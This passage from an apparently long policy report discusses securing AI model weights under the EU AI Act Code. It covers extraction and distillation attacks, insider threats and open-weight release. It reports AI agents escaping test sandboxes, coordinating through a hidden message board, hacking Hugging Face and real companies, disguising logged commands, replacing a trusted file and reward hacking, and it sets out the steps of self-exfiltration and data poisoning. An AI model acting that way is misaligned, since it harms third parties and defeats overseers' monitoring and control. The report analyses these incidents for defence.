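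Brown and colleagues also tried changing the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. They also tried constantly rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. They found a way to undo this for a single layer, but recovering a whole model looked much harder. The most promising method was a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records which data centre a copy came from and when. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived ordinary further training, but the researchers didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. A watermark can't prevent a theft, but the developer could use it to work out where to look for the intruder.

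None of these limits apply to someone who walks out with a drive.

### Working out weights from a model's answers

A customer with no access to the servers can sometimes calculate part of a model from its answers. In the last step of producing a token, a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a large table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the list has 16,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the 100,000 scores can't vary independently, because the model calculates them all from the same 16,000 numbers. Someone who collects slightly more than 16,000 complete sets of scores can work out the length of the list and then recover the table, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

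In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small commercial OpenAI models through their interface for less than $20. The interface showed probabilities for only a few tokens at a time, but customers could make chosen tokens more likely, so the researchers boosted each token in turn until the interface showed its probability. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the method. The same year, Finlayson and colleagues used related mathematics to estimate that the internal list in GPT-3.5 Turbo contains about 4,096 numbers.

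In the example, the final layer has 1.6 billion weights, or 0.16 percent of a trillion, and the method doesn't extend to the layers before it. Nobody has published a way to recover all the weights of a leading model from its answers. Because the attack needs little data, limits on quantity are not enough for Appendix 4.3. The provider also has to decide what kind of information an answer contains, and few customers need exact probabilities.

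### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

Distillation trains one model on another's answers, without recovering any of the other model's weights. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 requests against its Gemini model and called it intellectual property theft, according to The Decoder. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's AI lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation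 campaign against Claude* (2026). By September, Anthropic was attributing 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly three million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

The US government sided with the developers. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. The agencies said the companies bought access through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide where requests come from.

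China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). Alibaba did not answer the newspaper's request for comment on the June accusation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who saw Anthropic's accusation as an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

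Some of these claims are better supported than others. A provider can count exchanges on its own servers, and thousands of accounts that behave alike are hard to explain innocently. Linking those accounts to a particular company is harder, and showing what the company did with the answers is harder still. In July, researchers pointed out the lack of evidence that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model from American ones (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's Greg Brockman said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*).

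On 30 September, OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of taking part in a campaign that used a new encryption bypass against its reasoning models. OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the link, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

The US advisory also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the distillation period they give.

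### How much a distiller gains

The advisory says that distillation significantly shortened development and reduced its cost, but gives no figure for either. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified the role of distillation in China's AI sector. Measuring the gain for one model would require training it twice, with and without the other company's answers.

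DeepSeek published a comparison of this kind in 2025, using its R1 model as the teacher. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a US mathematics competition, while the same starting model solved 47 percent when trained with automatic feedback instead. A smaller model can therefore gain a great deal from a good teacher, at least in mathematics, and DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples. The result can't show how much a leading developer would gain, since its own model may already be nearly as good as the teacher. Brown and colleagues observe that models distilled through an interface typically perform significantly worse than the original.

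Egress limits offer almost no protection against distillation. If each exchange yields four kilobytes of text, three million exchanges a day come to 12 gigabytes, or 0.4 percent of the three terabytes that the example service sends out daily. All 151 million exchanges would come to about 600 gigabytes, less than a third the size of the weights.

### Is distillation "model theft"?

Neither Recital 115 nor Commitment 6 defines theft. Security researchers often use "model stealing" for copying a model's abilities as well as its weights. A purpose-based argument also supports treating both as theft. If the law aims to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, it should not matter much how they spread. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

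The narrower reading of "model theft" is more convincing, so ordinary distillation through a valid account probably falls outside the term. The distiller trains the weights of a different model itself and obtains only answers that the provider chose to send. Appendix 4 is almost entirely about protecting parameters. If training on a model's answers counted as theft, a provider could comply with the duty only by severely restricting its service.

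Commitment 6 also covers unauthorised access, which distillation often involves through fraud. Someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names, from a region the provider doesn't serve, lacks the provider's permission. The commitment concerns systemic risk, so it matters whether this access makes something dangerous more likely. A campaign to copy a model's writing style would hardly do so, but one that collects answers about finding software flaws might. Even where the cybersecurity duty doesn't apply, Article 55(1)(b) requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks from its model, which could include the spread of a dangerous ability through distillation.

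Breach of contract is the simplest claim against a distiller, and Anthropic and the US agencies both describe the campaigns as violations of terms of service. But a contract binds only its parties. The registered customer may be an intermediary using a false name in a country where suing is difficult, and the company that trains on the answers may never have agreed to the terms.

Trade-secret law protects only information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. This is a problem for claims over a model's ordinary answers, which anyone with an account can get, as the research institute LawAI points out. LawAI considers the best argument for such a claim to be that thousands of coordinated accounts reveal more than an ordinary customer could learn. It adds that the case would change if distillers obtained hidden reasoning or exact token probabilities. Similarly, the EU's Trade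 Secrets Directive generally allows people to study a product that is on public sale but treats unauthorised access to files containing a secret as unlawful.

OpenAI's September accusation may come closer to that line, because getting around encryption to read reasoning the provider had hidden would resemble a cyberattack much more than ordinary use does. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October the security company Xint described a flaw that let its researchers move reasoning between OpenAI's models, which could make distillation cheaper. A provider that leaves such a flaw unfixed has a security problem under Article 55, regardless of how a court would classify the distiller.

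### Which measures reduce distillation

Hiding the model's full reasoning and token probabilities is probably the most useful measure, since it makes each answer less valuable as training material. It also strengthens a later trade-secret claim. But honest customers lose a way to check how the model reached its answer.

The US agencies recommend looking for suspicious patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately reaches its maximum usage or a personal subscription with the traffic of a large company. Closing these accounts slows distillers, but the agencies report that some switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. They also recommend that developers, cloud companies and resellers compare their records, because a campaign spread across ten services may look harmless on each.

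Their third recommendation is to alter answers subtly when a provider suspects distillation, so that the distiller trains on worse material. This could harm many innocent customers. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 3,500 of them fraudulent, and its detector flags every fraudulent account but also one honest user in a thousand. About 100,000 honest users would then get worse answers without knowing it, and 97 percent of the flagged accounts would be innocent. A provider can more safely ask a suspicious customer to prove its identity, and reserve altered answers for accounts where it has strong evidence.

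The provider of a model with dangerous abilities can also restrict who gets an account. This reduces both distillation and ordinary misuse, but it turns away legitimate customers, and approved customers can still resell their access.

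## Guarding against insiders and against the models themselves

An engineer who maintains the serving software can already reach systems that an outside thief would have to break into. So can an AI agent that writes code for the company. Appendix 4.4 of the Code treats both as insiders and sets out four measures:

- background checks on employees and contractors who can reach unreleased weights or might reasonably gain access to them;
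- training that helps staff recognise and report insider threats;
- sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments for running a model's commands, to make it harder for the model to copy itself out;
- checks of the training data for signs of tampering.

The Code uses the term "(self-)exfiltration" for the loss of weights. Its glossary, which Zacherl reproduces, defines this as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by an unauthorised actor or the model itself. Under this definition, a model that opens the file containing its own weights without permission has probably exfiltrated them, even if it doesn't transfer them anywhere.

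### Employees who took AI secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In 2022 and 2023 he copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips, and the software that links them into supercomputers, to a personal cloud account. While working there, he was secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

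Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, took confidential files before leaving to start a company that Uber soon bought. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and received an 18-month prison sentence, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied secrets about its Grok model before accepting a job at OpenAI. As a precaution, a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there, without finding that he had taken anything.

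The two convictions concerned designs and documents, not weights. A background check on Ding in 2019 would probably have found nothing, since he began copying files about three years later. All three men were joining or starting another company, so a developer may learn more from watching for outside business interests and large downloads than from background checks. The developer can also end a person's access on the day they resign and review what they copied in the previous months.

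Court cases include only insiders who were caught and whose employers were willing to go public, so they are a poor guide to how common insider theft is. A conviction may deter others, but it can't make stolen information secret again.

### What employment and privacy law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a private employer process records of criminal convictions only where EU or national law authorises it. The Code is voluntary, so it can't authorise the processing, and Article 55 doesn't mention background checks. A developer with offices in several member states has to check each one's rules. Asking employees for consent rarely solves the problem, because regulators doubt that an employee can freely refuse.

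EU and US law both prohibit developers from refusing to hire people because of their ethnic origin, even out of concern about foreign espionage. Doing so would also be bad security, since bribery and extortion can work on anyone.

The law also limits how employers can monitor staff after hiring them. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee whose company had read his private messages, because the Romanian courts hadn't properly examined whether the company had warned him beforehand. In Germany, the works council, which employees elect, has a say in the use of technical systems that monitor staff. The AI Act bans software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

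An insider-threat programme could also catch whistleblowers. Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. A researcher who copies a document to show the AI Office that security is poor may look just like a thief in the company's logs.

These rules favour checking fewer people more closely. If hardened interfaces cut the number of people who can read the weights from 500 to 30, the developer has to justify only 30 intrusive checks. Some of the 30 may be outside evaluators, whose access to models the Code makes subject to the first point of Appendix 4.4.

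### Why an agent resembles an employee

In an AI agent, the model writes a command, separate software runs it, and the model uses the result to write the next command. An agent that helps with research needs a login to the code repository and permission to start jobs, and perhaps to read checkpoints. Like an employee, it can misuse that access or follow a stranger's instructions, such as ones hidden in a web page.

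Unlike an employee, an agent can run as thousands of copies at once, and the threat of dismissal or prison doesn't deter it. A second copy of the same model is also a poor choice to approve the first one's requests, because both may make the same mistake.

An agent's commands run in a sandbox, while its weights are on the serving machines, which may be in another building. Escaping the sandbox therefore doesn't give the agent its weights. To exfiltrate itself, the model would have to leave the sandbox, reach a machine that holds the weights, read them in decrypted form and send out a very large file. Sandboxes address the first step, and the encryption, access controls and egress limits in the rest of Appendix 4 address the other three. To keep running after exfiltration, the model would also need suitable chips elsewhere.

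### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test left their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents had no direct internet access and were not supposed to communicate with each other, but they could all reach an internal service for installing software. They used it to leave each other messages and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

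The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team saw an agent do both |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the software service | An alert led staff to the test, but they let it continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI found the takeover, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
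| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again and found exposed Hugging Face log-ins | OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning weren't running on these tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert prompted an investigation; OpenAI made the link on 20 July and disclosed it the next day |

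The security leaders who handled the failure in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI had seen signs of the problem about six weeks before the break-in, but the information hadn't reached the people who could have acted on it.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, examined the agents' messages and reasoning on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions by the attackers, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). But the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.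 In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters.

OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the agents already had the solutions but assumed in their reasoning that the scoring software would also check how they had got them. The software didn't check this, so the agents gained nothing by breaking in.

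Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved.

*OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some outside researchers thought the attack less impressive than it first appeared. They said it was noisy, used old techniques and should have been stopped. The agents did use log-ins that people had left exposed on the internet, which fits this view, but they also used several flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. The critics do seem right that OpenAI could have stopped the attack, since the company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached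 Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's models and three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, starting on 23 July. By the next day it had found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models' instructions said they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

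Each model behaved differently when it found signs that its target was real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it didn't stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated.
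- A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of this at the time, and neither did the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July. Anthropic cautioned that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. A month later, it called them "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues", according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The alignment issues were motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. The second description fits the evidence better, since a wrong setting explains how Opus 4.7 reached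 a real company but not why it continued after recognising that the company was real.

A correct setting wouldn't have prevented every case either. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

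### Did the agents take any weights?

Neither company has reported that its agents took model weights. Anthropic said that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of the three incidents, and that the tests ran on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems. OpenAI's summary of 26 August describes what its agents reached but doesn't address whether they could have copied weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to internal data sets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models.

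The incident at OpenAI was more serious. Its agents controlled a research cluster that supported the sandboxes, and obtained credentials for the services that store the company's secrets and manage its cloud accounts. OpenAI hasn't said whether those credentials could have led to the weights, but its remedies include tighter control over access to weights, which suggests it considered the danger real.

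The incidents are good evidence that agents can find their way through a developer's infrastructure faster than its staff notice. They are much weaker evidence about whether agents could steal weights. The agents were looking for a way to pass a test, and copying weights wouldn't have helped, so their leaving the weights alone doesn't show that the defences around them work. The agents also didn't show that they could move as much data as a model's weights contain without being noticed. One of the larger files they took was 731 megabytes. The two-terabyte model in the running example is about 2,700 times as large, and would still be about 27 times as large after hundredfold compression.

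OpenAI's clean-up also shows why a registry of weights matters. By 23 July the company had reported shutting down everything that used the research model's family and locking down the weights. It later found another checkpoint from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July.

### Permissions, isolation and logs

Many of OpenAI's test jobs shared one log-in to the software service. A developer can instead give each agent its own log-in, which expires when the task ends and gives access only to what the task needs. Staff can then tell which agent did what and shut out one without stopping the rest. But narrow permissions aren't enough on their own. In early July OpenAI withdrew the shared log-in, and within days the agents had found another way out.

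Agents also shouldn't be able to approve each other's requests. In one exchange, an agent noted in its reasoning that an attack on Hugging Face was unauthorised, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board, and the first went ahead. Other agents refused to take part, but a developer can't rely on such refusals.

Isolation has to cover everything a sandbox can reach. OpenAI had blocked the sandboxes' direct internet access, but the software service was connected to both them and the internet. The company has since removed that service from its research sandboxes and put two independent layers of network controls around high-risk work. Cleanup after a break-in also has to be thorough. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

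Logs are useful only if the agent can't change them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some commands in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts evaluated, though always on a small scale. According to OpenAI, the attempts it observed didn't affect the records that its graders and monitors use. The safest arrangement is to record commands on a separate machine that the agent can't reach.

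Developers also have to analyse the logs they collect. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used an open-weight model on its own computers. A developer should have a suitable model ready before an incident. It should also check the model's findings, since Wijk and colleagues described the AI agents they used in their own analysis as often unreliable.

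OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour is short compared with the 13 hours the agents needed at Hugging Face, but whether it is short enough to stop a theft of weights depends on the egress limit. At 100 megabytes a second, 360 gigabytes could leave in an hour, nearly three times the size of the example's weights after sixteenfold compression. At one megabyte a second, only 3.6 gigabytes could leave, less than a fifth of the weights even after hundredfold compression.

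OpenAI also paused some training, and in late August it still had its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on hold. Anthropic paused some training and cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and planned new rules for outside testers. The Code already requires outside evaluators to have appropriate information security, but a developer has to verify this itself. One attempt to reach a public website from inside the sandbox might have revealed Irregular's open connection before any test began.

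OpenAI later built a test of how often models attack infrastructure outside their task, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This improvement takes little effort, but if 700 agents would otherwise have joined an attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven. Testing may also miss the worst behaviour. Anthropic said in a later assessment of its incidents that reliably identifying the most concerning behaviour before release remains challenging.

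### Checking training data for tampering

An insider who can't copy a model may still be able to sabotage it. Someone who can add documents to the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model sees a particular phrase. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 such documents were enough, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. Their backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and a more dangerous one might be harder to plant.

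Reading samples of the data is unlikely to reveal so few documents. If a data set contains ten billion documents, an inspector who reads 100,000 of them at random has about a 0.25 percent chance of seeing any of the 250. Controlling changes to the data is more practical. The developer can record a digital fingerprint of each file when it approves the data, note who supplied the file, and check the files against the fingerprints just before training. This reveals later alterations, but not documents that were already malicious when the developer approved them.

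The checks also need to cover the exercises and software used in reinforcement learning. One OpenAI agent, whose task was to recreate a piece of software, found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for it, so training reinforced the cheating even though nobody had deliberately tampered with anything. In July, agents also replaced a trusted file in OpenAI's test system with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job used it. Checking the file's fingerprint before loading it would have exposed the substitution.

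## Deciding whether and how to release weights

Some developers publish their models' weights. The AI Act doesn't forbid this, even for the most capable models, and it exempts providers from some documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence. This exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, according to the Code's transparency chapter in Zacherl's copy. Article 55, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has no exception for open models, so a provider that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk must still evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents.

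### What a signatory must settle first

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory goes ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. If it hasn't, it can hold the model back, restrict who uses it, withdraw it or add protections, and then it must assess the risks again. These options all work for a model on the provider's own servers, but once the weights are public, the provider cannot recall them, even if the Commission orders it to.

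A provider that plans to publish weights must get the assessment right before release. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for, among other things, later improvements in the model's capabilities. For published weights, this margin has to cover years of work by strangers, who may train the model further or connect it to tools that didn't exist when it was released.

The method of release also affects which protections count. Measure 5.1 requires safety measures that hold up under attack, given how the provider will distribute the model, and mentions fine-tuning (further training on a small data set) as one form of attack. Trained refusals may be adequate for a hosted model whose users can't retrain it, but almost useless in one whose weights are published. The Code also requires testers to match the abilities of likely misusers, so before publication they should retrain the model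 for harmful purposes and measure what it can then do.

A signatory that assessed a model only for API use can't simply rely on that assessment if it later decides to publish the weights. Under Measure 7.6, if a deliberate change materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risks, the signatory must complete a new assessment before the change reaches the market. Publishing the weights is very probably such a change.

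### Releasing in stages

Measure 5.1 gives staged access as an example of a safety measure. A provider can start with vetted API users, admit more people as monitoring results come in, and hold back the weights at first. The developer in the running example might admit selected companies in April 2028, open the API to everyone in June and decide about the weights in early 2029.

The first two stages produce only limited evidence for the third. If the developer sees little misuse through the API between June and December, its filters may be working well, but those filters won't come with the downloaded weights. The developer needs to test the model separately without the filters.

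Developers already stage access to hosted models. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 after a narrower release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. Access can also be withdrawn and later restored. *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic restored its Fable 5 model to users worldwide on 1 July, after the US government lifted restrictions on it.

The Chinese company Moonshot left much less time between stages. It launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, 11 days later. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk.

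Waiting also deprives people of the benefits of using the weights. Suppose a six-month delay costs users €50 million in lost benefits but gives testers a 2 percent chance of finding a danger that would have caused €10 billion of harm if the weights had been public. Waiting then avoids an expected loss of €200 million (0.02 × €10 billion), four times its cost. If the chance is only 0.4 percent, the expected loss is €40 million and the developer should publish now. Nobody knows the real probability this precisely, but the calculation shows why publishing weights calls for more evidence than opening an API, which the developer can close again if it opened too early.

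### What a release can include

A developer can publish several things besides the final weights, and each has its own risks.

| Item | What outsiders gain | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | They can run and adapt the model on their own machines | No recall; users can remove refusals |
| Checkpoints | Researchers can study how abilities develop during training | Early versions lack safety training; late ones may be nearly as capable as the finished model |
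| Versions without safeguards | Testers can measure the model's full abilities | Anyone can misuse them immediately, without knowing how to retrain a model |
| Raw output probabilities | Users can see how confident the model is | They reveal part of the weights and help distillation |
| Reasoning traces (the model's written intermediate steps) | Users can check how the model reached an answer | They are good material for distillation and may contain dangerous details that the answer leaves out |
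| Training data | Researchers can reproduce results and look for tampering | Personal data, copyrighted works and hazardous documents become public |

Anyone who runs a model's final weights can read its output probabilities and reasoning traces, and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A developer that publishes the final weights therefore gains little by keeping the probabilities, the traces or a version without safeguards secret. It can still usefully withhold the training data and any checkpoint more dangerous than the published model. The Act requires a public summary of the training content, but not the data itself.

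### Access for outside evaluators

Even if a provider keeps its weights closed, the Code generally requires it to have independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks before release. The evaluators must have adequate access, which can include the model's reasoning, its raw outputs, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. It can also include gradients, which describe how a small change to each weight would affect the result.

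After release, signatories also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They can provide access through an API, on their premises, on hardware they supply or by publishing the weights. They don't have to provide this access, or arrange outside tests before release, for a model that is no riskier than one they have already assessed.

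Under the Code, signatories are to consider the security risks of deep access and take appropriate precautions. For many tests, developers can serve the version without refusals through an API, without moving the weights. Work on gradients needs more care because a full set contains one number for every weight, so for the trillion-parameter model it can take up as much space as the model itself. Evaluators can therefore work inside the protected network, as interpretability researchers do, and take out only their conclusions.

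A signatory may not store or analyse what evaluators type, or what the model answers, without the evaluators' express permission. This rule protects the integrity of the tests, since a signatory that knew the questions could train its model to pass them. But a security team that can't read an evaluator's commands will find it harder to tell whether the evaluator is testing the model or stealing its weights. The two sides could agree that the signatory monitors only the amount of data leaving and the files opened, and that an independent person keeps the full record sealed unless an alarm goes off.

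Evaluators also need protection from the company they are evaluating. Signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules after a model's release, such as not misusing customers' data. A signatory can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing it would materially increase the risk.

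Qualified evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. In June 2026 the AI Office was still collecting experts' views on the details, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). A signatory that can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search may proceed without one, but it must account for the extra uncertainty. A developer about to publish weights should usually treat that uncertainty as a reason to wait.

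### The debate about open weights

On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published an open letter supporting open weights. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open models increase competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without training it themselves.

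Another reason to release weights is that some safety research requires access to them, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that users can run an open model privately, and can rely on it because its developer can't alter or retire their copy.

Anthropic didn't sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted much of this. In a reply published by Anthropic, he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said the company had never advocated banning open weights. He wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

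Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue by selling access to closed ones. But OpenAI and Google signed the letter too, so a company's business doesn't fully predict its position.

The main disagreement is about whether a dangerous ability helps defenders more than attackers once everyone has it. The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see. Hugging Face's experience in July supports the first point. The company had to use an open model to analyse the attack on its systems after commercial models refused. However, a closed developer could meet the same need by giving vetted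 defenders a capable model with fewer refusals. The case for open weights is stronger for defenders whom no company would vet in time, or who can't send their logs to another company.

Amodei's main counterexample is biology, where he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* similarly argues that a model might help develop vaccines, but many people would die before they arrived. In computer security, the balance is less one-sided because a defender can use the same model to find and repair a flaw. Defenders can still be slow, though. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, observes that a hospital can't change tactics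 in a week as a ransomware gang can.

Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and this delay can help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which researchers used GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The victim only had to click once. A closed model might be able to do the same, but its provider could refuse the request or close the account. Browser makers could also reduce the danger by shortening the delay.

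### Can safeguards survive publication?

The safeguards in recent open models have been weak. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro's hacking abilities, the model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking a few more times. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated network. The testers didn't have to retrain the model to get it to do this.

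Two experiments from 2025 are more encouraging. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models that August, Eric Wallace and colleagues retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "high" level of risk. In biology it was at most slightly more capable than existing open models. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to publish.

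Comparing a model with existing open models is useful, but it can justify a long series of small increases in risk. If each new release raises the risk by 5 percent over the last, ten releases raise it by 63 percent (1.05^10 = 1.63), even though no single developer has added much. Signatories to the Code therefore need to measure a model against fixed levels of risk as well as against earlier models.

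In the other 2025 experiment, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The resulting models still contained little knowledge of the subject after hostile retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and their other abilities weren't noticeably worse. However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt, for example from a search engine. Filtering would probably work less well for hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with ordinary programming knowledge.

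Filtering could make some future open models safer, but it does nothing for weights that are already public. For now, a developer should base its release decision on what the model can do without its trained refusals. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a hosted model, which the provider can fix after the first harm appears, but poor for weights that could help someone cause a pandemic, because the developer cannot recall them once they are released.

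### When the security commitment ends

Under Commitment 6, signatories protect a model's weights until the weights are "publicly available for download" or the signatory has securely deleted them. Publication ends this duty because the weights are no longer secret. However, a provider can't publish weights just to avoid securing them, because Measure 4.2 requires it to find the risks acceptable first.

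The wording doesn't specify who has to make the weights available, so read literally, the commitment would also end if a thief posted them online. The provider would still have to report the incident and deal with the resulting risks, and the AI Office could still ask whether the provider had protected the weights adequately before the theft.

Publishing one version of a model probably doesn't end the commitment to protect the others. In the Code's glossary, "model" refers to the relevant version, as the context requires. If the developer in the example publishes its April model, it should keep protecting an unreleased version with better programming skills, even though both come from the same training run.

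### When an open model overtakes a closed one

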